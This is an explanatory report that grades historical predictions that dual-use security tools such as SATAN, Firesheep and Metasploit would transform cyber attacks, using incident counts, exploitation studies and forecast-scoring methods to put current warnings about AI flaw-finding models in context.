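# How accurate were past predictions that new dual-use tools would transform attacks?

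## What was predicted, and how can an old forecast be scored?

In computer security, dual-use tools are programs that both defenders and attackers use. For example, an administrator can scan a network for weak spots to learn what needs repair, and an intruder can run the same scanner to find a way in. SATAN, a scanner that Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema created in 1995, was among the earliest, and it set the standard for many later ones, according to Inside Network Security Assessment's *A Brief History of Security Tools*. By about 2018, many kinds of hacking tools were free to anyone, according to the *Joint report on publicly available hacking tools* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The tools' users included hostile states, organised criminals, amateurs and penetration testers, whom organisations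 pay to break into their own systems.

Since the 1990s, experts have warned that one new dual-use tool after another would transform attacks. Their reasoning is nearly always that the tool will find or use weaknesses faster than owners can repair them. TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* lists this among the most common concerns about Metasploit, an attack framework, which is a toolkit that packages many ready-made break-in methods behind one interface. The current warnings are about AI. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) says that attackers can use the flaws AI finds at greater speed and scale than before, and that defenders should look for help from the same models. Days later, according to OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026), Britain's NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave",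 a surge of urgent software updates.

How much weight to give warnings that new dual-use tools will transform attacks depends partly on how earlier warnings turned out. This is hard to judge because "transform" has several meanings and few of the earlier warnings included a date by which the change would happen.

### Flaws, fixes and attacks

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or method that uses it. A patch is the vendor's repair, and a workaround is a manual change that protects the system until a patch is available. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use, or could use, before a fix exists. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google's threat analysts, uses a narrower definition that counts only flaws someone maliciously exploited before a patch was public.

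Exploitation in the wild means observed use of a vulnerability against real targets, as opposed to a laboratory demonstration. The US cyber security agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities exploited in this way. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. A failed attempt counts, even against a honeypot, which is a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept (code that shows an exploit would work) do not count, though CISA grants that publishing a proof of concept can make attacks more likely. The distinction between demonstration and exploitation matters a great deal when scoring old forecasts, because a demonstration can be sound and still have no consequences. The catalogue gives only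 a minimum count of exploited vulnerabilities, because it lists only those with an official identifier and a clear remedy.

### Five things "transform" can mean

A person who says that a tool will transform attack may have any of these in mind:

| Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|
| More attacks | The number of attacks, or of victims, per year |
| Faster attacks | Time-to-exploit: the average time between the release of a fix and the first observed exploitation, negative if attacks come first |
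| Less skill needed | Amateurs doing what only experts could do before |
| Greater losses | Money, disruption, harm to people |
| A shifted offense-defense balance | What an attacker must spend to succeed, relative to what a defender must spend to prevent it |

One tool can change some of these measures and not others. Mimikatz, which dates from 2007 and was not originally a hacking tool, collects the passwords and other credentials of people logged in to a Windows computer. Only an intruder who is already inside can use it, so there is little reason to expect it to cause more break-ins. It changed what happened after a break-in. According to the NCSC and its partners, hackers used it in 2011 against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates websites use to prove their identity, and DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy within a month. In 2017 it helped the NotPetya malware spread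 from machine to machine. Losses rose in those cases, and moving through a network took less skill because scripts could automate much of the work. The effect on the balance between attackers and defenders is less clear, because newer versions of Windows stopped keeping readable passwords in memory by default and organisations around the world re-examined their defences. A 2007 forecast that Mimikatz would transform attacks would have been right about losses and, as far as anyone can tell, wrong about frequency.

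Across the whole field, attacks also got faster without a steady rise in the number of exploited zero-days. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, all within the range of 60 to 100 that has held since 2021. Average time-to-exploit was 63 days in 2018 and has since turned negative, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Exploits were the way in for 32% of the intrusions in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a review of the security company's investigations during 2025, so a better exploit-writing tool would not directly affect the other two thirds or so.

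All such counts include only what somebody noticed, so they can make attacks appear to grow faster or slower than they really do. Browser flaws fell to less than a tenth of the zero-days in Google's 2025 count. This suggests that browsers have become harder to attack, but the analysts also think attackers have become better at hiding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the possibility that a recorded rise in attacks partly reflects better detection.

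Predictions of catastrophic losses are hard to score because "catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* recalls a 2010 cover of The Economist on cyber war, which showed a city skyline under attack, and the warning of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" from Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary. It concludes that the predicted catastrophes never came, but it also reports that WannaCry and NotPetya, two attacks within six weeks in 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage. Panetta's phrase evokes mass casualties, and in that sense he has been wrong so far. Whether he was right about financial damage is debatable, because the phrase contains no number.

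The offense-defense balance is the most ambitious of the five and the worst measured. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it as the comparative investment each side needs for victory, an idea from military studies. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) found that writers also use the term for the extent of damage, the power to coerce, and even the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. He also notes that cost estimates for offensive operations differ by a factor of up to a million. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible and thinks it is more useful to ask whether a technology shifts the balance from its current position. This approach is sensible, but it means that a forecast about the balance needs a stated measure before anyone can grade it.

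People sometimes mean a sixth thing, a new kind of attack. This report does not grade novelty separately, because a new kind of attack that changed none of the five would hardly matter. But the ambiguity can mislead readers. In January 2024 the NCSC judged it "almost certain" that within two years AI would make cyber attacks both more numerous and more damaging. Its chief executive, Lindy Cameron, said at the same time that the use of AI in attacks was "evolutionary not revolutionary" and would not transform the risk in the near term, as Greenberg reported in *NCSC Warns Ransomware Threat to Rise with AI*. The two statements are consistent, because she was predicting more attacks and greater losses by familiar methods, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily have taken the forecast for a prediction of upheaval.

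### Grading a warning

Scoring an old forecast starts with writing down the claim, who made it, when, the date by which it should have come true (its horizon), and a measurement that would settle the matter. Direction, size and date then each get a separate mark, and the marks combine into four grades:

- **Hit:** right in direction, size and date.
- **Partial hit:** right in direction, but not in both size and date.
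- **Miss:** wrong in direction, or no measurable effect.
- **Open:** not yet decidable.

A forecaster who named no size or no date cannot score a hit, because they took no risk of being wrong on that point. An undated warning can also never strictly fail, so the grader has to judge it by what has happened so far.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts that reached ten years or more ahead and found little, largely because so many were too vague to judge. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 has dates, but it can't be scored until someone defines "reliable". "This tool will transform attacks" has the same problem, because someone must first define "transform".

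The NCSC's 2024 judgement is about as good as official warnings get, with a named author, a two-year horizon and a probability term from a published scale of likelihoods. But it doesn't specify the size of the effect, so it can score at most a partial hit. It also predicts that AI will cause an increase in the number of attacks, so a rise alone would not confirm it. In February 2026, just after the two years had run out, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described AI's exact effect on attack frequency as unknown, which is why the scoring needs an "open" grade for such forecasts.

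A score should also account for how difficult the forecast was. If attacks were already rising, a prediction of more attacks was easy to get right. The forecast should be compared with a simple extension of the existing trend, but Muehlhauser found that old forecasting exercises seldom allow this comparison.

### The Brier score, and why it rarely applies

Where forecasters do give probabilities, there is a better instrument than four rough grades. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, defined the score as

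P = (1/n) × Σ (f − E)²

where n is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome, and E is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. The sum runs over every forecast and every possible outcome, including the outcome that the event fails to occur. Zero is perfect. Two is the worst possible, and it takes complete certainty about something false to earn it.

Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance that criminals will use a new tool within two years, and they do. The contribution is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02, which is excellent. The same analyst gives a 70% chance that losses will double in that time, and they do not. That contributes (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. The average is 0.50, exactly what the analyst would have got by saying 50% both times. One confident success and one fairly confident failure have cancelled out. (Many modern writers count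 only the outcome forecast, which halves all these numbers.)

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating their honest probability. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is 2[p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²]. Its slope with respect to f is 4(f − p), so the expected score is lowest (best) when f equals p. The score also allows a comparison with a simple baseline, which old technology forecasts lack. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19, so the forecaster knew something beyond the local climate.

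Hardly any warning about a hacking tool can be scored with this formula, because hardly any gives a probability, f. In a 2015 Edge master class, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has long studied expert prediction, described pundits who appear to make risky predictions but don't. They describe a vivid scenario and leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood. Words are a poor substitute for a number because people interpret them so differently. Workshop participants who were asked what a "fair chance" of success meant gave answers from 15% to 75%, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*.

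Some of these vague forecasts can still be scored, though it takes a lot of work. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) took 237 predicted events from fourteen intelligence and political documents. They asked several readers what probability each text implied, and asked other people, who had not seen the documents, whether each event had happened. The readers agreed fairly well about the probabilities, but the outcomes were harder to settle. When two raters both gave a definite true or false, they agreed 79% of the time, and 50 of the 237 events ended with no settled answer. Even careful graders with hindsight will therefore disagree about many vague forecasts, and any grades for old security warnings, including those given in this report, depend partly on judgement.

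### Which forecasts survive to be scored

A warning qualifies for grading if a named person or organisation made it near the time of the tool's release and it predicted an outcome that someone could later check. These conditions exclude rumour and hindsight, but they don't correct for people remembering some forecasts and forgetting others. Muehlhauser observed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few prescient forecasts, while writers who doubt it list a few that were badly wrong, and that neither list is a representative sample.

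Loud alarms stay on record because newspapers print them, but a correct warning can be forgotten. In the mid-1990s Adam Young and Moti Yung, at Columbia University, saw that cryptography, long regarded as purely protective, could also help an attacker, whose malware could lock a victim's files so that only the attacker could unlock them, for a fee. Presenting the idea at a conference in 1996, they suggested that attackers might demand electronic money and recommended good backups. They later recalled in *Cryptovirology*, published in Communications of the ACM, that some listeners called the scheme pointless and others insisted that no victim would ever pay. By 2017 ransomware was an industry worth an estimated $1 billion a year. Even this forecast would have trouble meeting the conditions above, because it concerned a technique rather than a newly released tool and, in their account, had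 no date.

Sceptics' errors are forgotten at least as quickly. Peter Norton, whose name later became a famous brand of antivirus software, said in a 1988 interview that computer viruses were an urban legend, like the crocodiles in the sewers of New York. The story survives in *1988 The Game Begins*, a history by the antivirus company Dr. Solomon's, which had a commercial interest in telling it. A tally of alarms leaves out such mistakes, so it can show how often the people who raised the alarm were right, but not whether the people who dismissed it did any better.

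Together, these gaps probably make the alarmists look somewhat worse than they were, including in the final count of hits and misses, though nobody can say by how much. Victims who keep quiet add to the distortion. A virus set to go off on Friday 13 January 1989 drew television crews to Dr. Solomon's. While they were there, a staff member from an infected corporation arrived and asked for anonymity, so Dr. Solomon's passed him off as one of its own employees. British Rail publicly admitted an outbreak and came to regret it, because journalists pestered its computer support man for interviews long afterwards.

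## Did SATAN wreck the internet in 1995?

SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, examined computers over a network and listed their known weaknesses without breaking in. It checked which services each machine offered to outsiders, such as file sharing or mail, and compared the results with a set of common mistakes and unpatched flaws. For each problem, it showed a short tutorial on the danger and the remedy. Farmer, who had run network security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics until shortly before the release, wrote SATAN with Venema, a Dutch security researcher.

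They announced SATAN a month ahead in a post to Usenet, the internet's discussion groups. In *What SATAN Is* (1995) they called the program a "two-edged sword" but pointed out that every problem it checked for was well known, that intruders had long exploited those problems, and that intruders already had more capable tools. SATAN made the problems more convenient to find. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, explained that the flaws had all been published, but that in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look them up. With SATAN, anyone with a Unix computer could check any network they chose for all of them.

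Farmer could have sold licences for SATAN, but he gave it away on 5 April 1995, his 33rd birthday, according to Gallivan (1995) in *InternetWorld DIARY*. He reasoned that administrators would not look for holes until they were pushed, and that restricting the tool to trusted people would not work. The fugitive hacker Kevin Mitnick had already broken into his system and taken an early copy, which supported the second point. Silicon Graphics fired Farmer over the planned release. People downloaded SATAN more than 10,000 times within a few weeks, according to Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026). That essay, sponsored by a free-speech organisation, likens the episode to the alarm over Claude Mythos, Anthropic's flaw-finding AI model.

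### Rifles, rocket launchers and a virus that fizzled

The best-known critic was Donn Parker, a veteran security consultant at the research institute SRI. He said releasing SATAN was "like distributing high-powered rocket launchers throughout the world, free of charge". He also thought the internet was about to be "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy". Mike Higgins, who led the US Defense Department's computer security team, compared the release to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old", as Erickson (1995) reported in *Call Me Irresponsible*, an editorial in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal.

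A third comparison to a weapon became the most quoted. Pessimists Archive credits Paul Cubbage, of the market research firm Dataquest, with saying that the release was like mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses and hoping that no crazy teenager got one. The attribution is uncertain. *PROTECTING NETWORKS WITH SATAN* (1998), the publisher O'Reilly's announcement of a handbook for the program, attributes the line to the Oakland Tribune, and Brown attributes a version of it to an unnamed industry newspaper.

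Farmer himself said the release would cause "some serious damage to some people" and that he was not naive enough to think nobody would abuse it. He disagreed with Parker about whether the benefit would be larger than the harm.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University made the most careful forecast. It had collected reports of internet break-ins since 1988 and had examined SATAN before the release. In its April 1995 advisory, it said that people were likely to use the program for malicious as well as legitimate purposes, and that an easy, widely available scanner raised the threat to sites that had not fixed known flaws. It also said that someone might later add break-in code to SATAN.

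By contrast, Joshua Quittner of Time magazine predicted that SATAN would be the "Michelangelo of 1995". Michelangelo was a computer virus set to destroy data on 6 March 1992. Newspapers had warned that it would ruin millions of machines, but it did comparatively little damage that day.

### What the incident counts show

CERT's yearly totals are the nearest thing to a measurement. CDRinfo reproduced the table:

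| Year | Incidents reported to CERT | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1,334 | +73% |
| 1994 | 2,340 | +75% |
| 1995 | 2,412 | +3% |
| 1996 | 2,573 | +7% |
| 1997 | 2,134 | −17% |
| 1998 | 3,734 | +75% |

Growth in reported incidents nearly stopped in 1995, the year SATAN came out. The number of connected computers roughly doubled that year in the Network Wizards survey, the usual measure at the time, so reported incidents per computer fell by about half. Redmondmag's *CERT Look How We've Grown* (2001) noted that reported incidents fell only once between 1988 and 2001, in 1997.

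These totals have serious weaknesses. One incident might involve a single site or thousands. Commenting on the 1995 figures, CERT attributed the slowdown partly to newer response teams taking some of the reports, partly to sites handling repeat incidents themselves, and partly to its own staff getting better at recognising when several reports belonged to one large incident. It also warned that the totals did not show how much more sophisticated intruders' toolkits had become, or how readily experts shared them with novices. Attacks could therefore have risen moderately even where the totals stayed flat.

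CERT's records are very unlikely to have missed widespread damage to the internet. John Howard, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, used them to reconstruct 4,299 incidents from 1989 to 1995. *Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998) put the chance that a severe incident went unreported at 4% or less. Break-ins grew more slowly than the internet over the whole period. Denial-of-service attacks, which knock a system offline, were the main exception. A typical computer on the internet could expect at most about one incident of any kind in 45 years. Scanners such as SATAN appeared in 2.6% of the incidents. That figure understates their use, because only 18% of the records mentioned any tool, but scanners appeared in only about one in seven of the records that did.

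### The scanner that intruders did use

Two days after the release, Christopher Klaus, who ran a small security company, posted a mocking message to Bugtraq, a mailing list where specialists discussed vulnerabilities. In *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, Klaus (1995) wrote that the internet had survived and that he doubted many hackers would ever use the program. It needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot for the time, and had crashed his 16-megabyte machine. It also depended on other software, including the programming language Perl, which he thought most hackers could not install. Because it worked through a web browser, an intruder would have to run it from his own computer or send the display back there, either of which would give him away.

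Ley (1995), of the German response team DFN-CERT, disputed nearly all of this in his reply, *Re: SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*. He wrote that real Unix systems had enough memory, that Perl was among the easiest packages to install, and that SATAN could collect its data from the command line with no browser. He also noted that Klaus had ended his message by advertising a new version of his own scanner, the Internet Security Scanner (ISS), as smaller, simpler and more thorough. Ley asked whether intruders or administrators were supposed to use the slimmer ISS if SATAN's bulk would put intruders off.

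CERT's bulletins over the following months partly answered him. In July, *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (1995) listed the most common kinds of attack and described a large increase in attacks on NFS, a system for sharing files between Unix machines. Programs to automate these attacks were circulating widely. SATAN checked for NFS weaknesses, but CERT did not name it. In September, *CERT Summary CS-95:02* (1995) named another scanner, ISS, which intruders had used to scan large ranges of addresses before taking complete control of many systems. By November CERT was receiving several reports of such attacks every week, according to *CERT Summary CS-95:03* (1995), which also recommended that administrators run ISS on their own networks.

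The critics were right that intruders would use free scanners to find victims, but they focused on the wrong scanner. Much of what they feared was also already happening, since CERT had first issued an advisory about ISS in 1993. Klaus's technical objections may partly explain the difference. But SATAN's absence from the bulletins does not prove that intruders did not use it, because the bulletins covered only the main trends and victims often could not tell which program had probed them.

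Defenders also prepared for SATAN specifically. Within three weeks of the release, programmers had written two detectors, Courtney and Gabriel, that alerted administrators to a SATAN scan. In May the US Department of Energy's response team issued *Protecting IBM AIX Systems Against SATAN* (1995), a bulletin for users of IBM's version of Unix. Parker deplored the publicity, but some of it probably reduced the harm he predicted.

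### Did administrators fix their systems?

Farmer's defence of the release depended on this, and the early signs were bad. CERT's *Widespread Attacks on Internet Sites* (December 1995) described a campaign against hundreds of sites. The intruders used automated tools to look for weaknesses in NFS and in NIS, which distributed account information between Unix machines, and many of the attacks succeeded. CERT had already published advice on every vulnerability they exploited. In June 1996, CERT's manager, Richard Pethia, told a US Senate subcommittee that there was no evidence of better security features in most products. He also said that organisations did not necessarily install the patches vendors released, because the work could be too slow or too complex for their staff.

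In November and December 1996, Farmer scanned about 2,200 computers without asking their owners and published the results as *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (1996). Most of the computers hosted prominent web sites, which he took mainly from the Yahoo directory. For comparison, he drew 469 others more or less at random from the Network Wizards tables. He used SATAN 1.1.1, the version from April 1995, with some additional tests, and did not break into any of the computers. In the survey's *Conclusions and Recommendations*, "red" means that an intruder could get in with a few simple commands or a widely published program. "Yellow" means a less immediate danger, or signs of a red problem that only a more intrusive test could confirm.

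| Type of site | Computers | Red | Yellow | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 660 | 36% | 33% | 68% |
| Credit unions | 274 | 20% | 31% | 51% |
| US federal bodies | 47 | 38% | 23% | 62% |
| Newspapers | 312 | 39% | 31% | 70% |
| Sex sites | 451 | 26% | 41% | 66% |
| All prominent sites | 1,734 | 31% | 34% | 65% |
| Random comparison group | 469 | 17% | 16% | 33% |

Twenty months after the release, nearly two-thirds of these prominent machines had apparent weaknesses that a free, famous program, with a few additions, could find. They did about twice as badly as the random group. Farmer thought this was because they ran more services, and because organisations were rushing onto the web expecting to buy security ready-made. Hardly anyone noticed him scanning. His *Testing methodology* records three e-mails in response, two of them from the 1,700 or so prominent sites, although the scans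 left traces in the machines' logs and Courtney would have detected them.

Farmer called his figures upper limits because some yellow warnings would prove harmless. Garfinkel (1996) reported in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* that Venema, who reviewed the data, called the figures conservative because SATAN recognised only widely known problems. Both can be right. In 1996 a bank's web site was mostly an advertisement, and breaking into it did not give access to anyone's money.

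The larger difficulty is that nobody had run the same survey before SATAN's release in April 1995, so the figures show how insecure the sites were at the end of 1996 but not whether insecurity had fallen. Many of the sites were also new, so their owners could not have fixed them in response to the release. Some administrators surely ran SATAN and repaired what it found. But if the program had ended complacency among administrators in general, the survey should have found much better security.

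### Grades

| Forecast | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parker: the internet completely wrecked | Miss | The internet kept growing and reported incidents barely rose |
| Cubbage (or the Oakland Tribune) and Higgins: a weapon in children's hands | Miss | No measurable wave of attacks by beginners with SATAN |
| CERT: more danger to sites with unfixed flaws | Open | Intruders did scan and enter such sites, but the known cases involve ISS or unnamed tools |
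| Farmer: serious damage to some people | Open | One bad case would make it true, and CERT's bulletins do not identify one |
| Quittner: the Michelangelo of 1995 | Hit | A loud alarm, and little visible effect in the year he named |
| Klaus: few hackers will use it | Partial hit | Apparently right, but he gave no date |
| Farmer and Venema: administrators will fix their systems | Miss | No measurable improvement by the end of 1996 |

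Parker had said that the wreck was imminent, but a month after SATAN's release he conceded to the Los Angeles Times that his predictions had not yet come true, and implied that they still would. His defenders could argue that he was only early, since reports to CERT later soared, to 9,859 in 1999 and 137,529 in 2003. But that rise came too late to fit his prediction, and by 1998 O'Reilly was selling SATAN's handbook to administrators as a routine aid. The two open grades will probably stay open, because nobody collected the evidence that could settle them.

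### Firesheep, fifteen years later

In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser, and repeated Farmer's argument almost exactly. Many large web sites at the time encrypted the page where users typed their passwords but sent everything else unencrypted, including the cookie, a small piece of data that identified a logged-in user. Anyone on the same open wireless network could copy the cookie and act as that user. Specialists had known this for years. Firesheep let people do it with a click, and they downloaded it more than 100,000 times in about a day.

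The fear was that strangers in cafés would take over each other's Facebook and Twitter accounts in large numbers. Some did try, but nobody seems to have counted the victims, and most of the warnings were too vague to grade. Butler's own aim, to embarrass large sites into encrypting everything, is easier to check. Facebook offered full encryption as an option in January 2011 and made it the default for all users by mid-2013. Twitter offered the option in March 2011 and made it the default in early 2012. This counts as a partial hit for Butler. The sites moved in the direction he wanted, but he had set no date, and Firesheep was only one of the pressures on them. Google had already made encryption the default for Gmail in January 2010, and Facebook was dealing with the mass theft of Tunisian users' passwords in the same month it introduced its option.

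Butler's bet probably worked better than Farmer's because a handful of companies, all sensitive to bad publicity, could protect hundreds of millions of people by changing their own servers. SATAN's warnings went to thousands of administrators, many of them short of time or training, who each had to fix their own machines.

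## Did Metasploit and other public attack frameworks arm unskilled attackers?

SATAN only listed a computer's weaknesses, but Metasploit also exploits them. HD Moore, a penetration tester at a small security company, released it in October 2003. His team depended on exploits that strangers had posted online, most of which were poorly documented and hard to adapt to a new target. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recalled starting the project partly as a game, with the target network as the map and the exploits as weapons.

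Metasploit packages exploits with payloads, which are the code that runs on a machine once an exploit has let the user in, for example to control the machine remotely. Because both come in a standard format, a user can combine an exploit with any compatible payload instead of writing a new program for each attack. Version 1.0 had 11 exploits. Version 2.0, released on 7 April 2004, had 18 exploits and 27 payloads. In *Metasploit Framework 2.0 Released!*, Moore (2004) advertised many of the exploits as either the only public ones or much more reliable than the alternatives.

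By January 2005, launching an attack took a few clicks on a web page, though Fisher (2005), in *Open-Source Tool Roots Out More Exploits*, noted that users still needed some skill to find a vulnerable machine and choose the right payload. Two companies, Core Security and Immunity, already sold similar products. Metasploit was free. By late 2006 it contained more than 150 exploits, and about 90,000 internet addresses had downloaded the latest version that year, according to CRN's *Is The Metasploit Hacking Tool Too Good?*

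### What people expected in 2004

Many specialists dismissed Metasploit 2.0 as a toy for "script kiddies", security slang for beginners who run other people's attack programs without understanding them. In *Security tool more harmful than helpful?*, Lemos (2004) published forecasts from both sides the day after the release.

Peter Lindstrom, research director of the consultancy Spire Security, expected Metasploit to interest about ten academics and serious researchers. He also expected "10,000 kiddies who will blow each other's virtual brains out", with companies' security staff caught in the middle. The research firm Forrester had recently reported that attacks "explode" once someone turns an exploit into an easy script. Stephen Northcutt of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, disagreed. He said attackers were already writing exploits by hand, "so this doesn't actually change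 anything".

Moore accepted that Metasploit would make attacks easier, but he expected it to speed up repairs too. He said that many organisations did not patch until a working exploit existed, and that an administrator who could demonstrate a break-in would find it easier to get money and staff for patching.

Only one of the forecasts gave a time frame. Fendley (2004), in *2 Cisco Vulnerabilities, New Auto-Executing Virus Capabilities (Bugbear.C), MacOS X Security Update*, a daily bulletin from SANS's Internet Storm Center, passed on speculation about a noticeable increase in attacks or malware using Metasploit "over the next few months". Nobody can check this properly because CERT stopped publishing its incident totals after 2003. It stopped because automated tools had made attacks so common that the totals were no longer informative.

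CERT's decision also shows that automated attack was a large problem before Metasploit had much effect. In January 2003, nine months before version 1.0, the SQL Slammer worm infected 75,000 systems. Its author drew largely on a proof of concept that the researcher David Litchfield had presented at a conference, for a flaw that already had a patch. Litchfield later told TechTarget that the worm "shook my academic bubble" and changed his view of publishing such code. Slammer was strong evidence that published exploits could do great harm, but the harm came from one capable programmer rather than many beginners.

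### Do attacks increase when exploit code is public?

The most detailed data on this question come from two reports by analysts at the Cyentia Institute, a research company. The reports cover all public exploit code, not just Metasploit's.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* examined the more than 18,000 vulnerabilities added in 2019 to the CVE List, the public register of known flaws. It found evidence of exploitation for 473 of them, most of which saw little use. Among the least-exploited three-quarters of these, fewer than one in 11,000 organisations detected attacks on a typical flaw. Attacks on only about 6% of the 473 reached one organisation in a hundred. When exploit code was released before the patch, exploitation happened 47 days earlier on average. In those cases, attackers were ahead of defenders for 12 of the study's 15 months, compared with about 9 months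 overall. Attackers counted as ahead when the share of eventual targets already attacked exceeded the share of vulnerable machines already fixed.

For the second report, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, the analysts used 59,695 vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2020 and repair records from nearly 500 organisations, which together had 13 million machines and other assets. The security company Fortinet contributed records of attacks that its devices had detected. With more data and a longer period, the gap grew from 47 days to 98. The analysts then tested three possible explanations for it:

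| Hypothesis | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early code leads owners to repair sooner, which helps defenders | Average repair time in the first year | 63 days when code came before the patch, 53 days when it came after: rejected |
| Early code helps defenders notice attacks that were already happening | Release dates of detection rules, and detections afterwards | Rules arrived later when code came first, and few detections followed at once: rejected |
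| Early code lets attackers start sooner | Attack activity with and without public code | Nearly 15 times the activity, across 6 times as many organisations, where code was public: not rejected |

The second test was whether a new detection rule produced a burst of alarms on its first day, as it should if attackers had already been using the flaw unnoticed. For 17% of the vulnerabilities, someone detected an attack that day. But these first-day alarms made up less than 0.2% of all detections, so most of the attacks did come later.

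Attackers exploited 3.7% of the vulnerabilities. Public exploit code existed for 6.5%, and 1.3% had public code and were exploited. It follows that attackers exploited one in five of the vulnerabilities with public code and about one in forty of the others. Nearly two-thirds of the exploited vulnerabilities had no known public code, so withholding code would not have prevented those attacks.

### What else could explain the difference

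Public exploit code and heavy attack can occur together even if the code makes no difference, because an easily exploited flaw in important software attracts both attackers and researchers who write exploit code for it. Attacks can also lead to public code. Moore told TechTarget in about 2012 that nearly every recent Metasploit exploit for browsers and similar programs was a cleaned-up copy of an attack already found in use. Detection may also bias the comparison, since defenders can study published code and write rules that recognise it.

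Some evidence suggests that these factors are not the whole explanation. The analysts found only a very weak link between how widely organisations used a product and how often attackers targeted it. When they compared only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, which makes the two groups more alike, the difference rose to nearly 30-fold. But they did not match flaws by how easy they were to exploit or by how much an attacker could gain. Public code probably increases attacks, but by less than the 15-fold difference suggests. Kenna's claim that the work "ruled out all other hypotheses" is too strong, because the analysts tested only three.

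Kenna also paid for the research and supplied much of the data. It sells software that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to repair first, so it benefits from a finding that most flaws can wait and that public exploit code marks the urgent ones. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the work, though the reports give enough detail for readers to find their weak points. Rapid7, the security company that bought Metasploit in 2009, has the opposite interest.

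The two volumes also differ on who is usually ahead. Attackers led for most of the period in the first, but defenders led throughout the two years covered in the second. For the second volume, the analysts had added data and measured from the date a flaw was published instead of the date its patch came out. A result this sensitive to the starting date is weak evidence about the overall offense-defense balance.

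### Did publication speed up repairs?

These figures are evidence against Moore's argument. If working exploits pushed owners to act, repairs should have been faster when the code came out early, but they were ten days slower. This does not show that publishing the code slowed repairs, because repair times were measured from the flaw's publication and some owners in the early-code group may still have been waiting for a patch. But if early code had sped up repairs substantially, the difference should have been visible in these figures.

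The choice of product made far more difference. Organisations took about 22 days to repair half of their vulnerabilities in Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP's business software. The analysts credited Google's and Microsoft's frequent automatic updates. As with Firesheep, a few large companies could greatly improve security.

Publishing bugs and exploits may do more to make vendors fix flaws than to make customers install the fixes, though the Kenna data do not test this directly. Early in 2006, after Moore released an exploit for an unpatched flaw in how Windows handled certain image files, Microsoft released the patch five days early. CRN credited the exploit for the early release, but criminals were already using the flaw, which gave Microsoft another reason to hurry. That July, Moore published a browser bug every day. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, responded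 quickly. Apple did not reply, though it fixed one of the bugs in September.

### Eight successes in 1,223 attempts

Kenna's data record attacks on organisations, mostly attempts that a sensor noticed. They do not show whether the attacker got in or was a beginner. *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (Holm and Sommestad, 2017) tested what a beginner could achieve against 204 vulnerable machines. The two researchers, from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, used a cyber range, an isolated network for practice and experiments. They scanned the machines automatically, chose exploits that matched the results, and ran each one by a fixed procedure without adjusting it to the target.

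Eight of 1,223 attempts succeeded, about one in 150. All eight used the same Metasploit exploit, for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2008. Holm and Sommestad concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who could not tune them. Their test did not cover attacks that trick a person into opening a file or visiting a web page, where a beginner might do better.

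This counts against "HD Moore's Law", a maxim from Joshua Corman, then at the internet company Akamai, that "Casual attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit". Metasploit had many times more exploits in 2017 than in 2004, but in this test only one of them would have helped a casual attacker.

The Swedish result and Kenna's are compatible. Holm and Sommestad measured the chance that one untuned attempt succeeds, and Kenna's analysts measured how many attempts occur. Even at a success rate of one in 150, an attacker who tried a million machines would get into more than 6,000, although a real scan would do worse because most machines on the internet do not have the flaw. The attackers may also be skilled. Someone who understands a published exploit can repair it, adapt it to the target and build it into malware without having to work out how to attack the flaw. Public code could therefore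 cause many more attacks while giving little help to the people Lindstrom had in mind.

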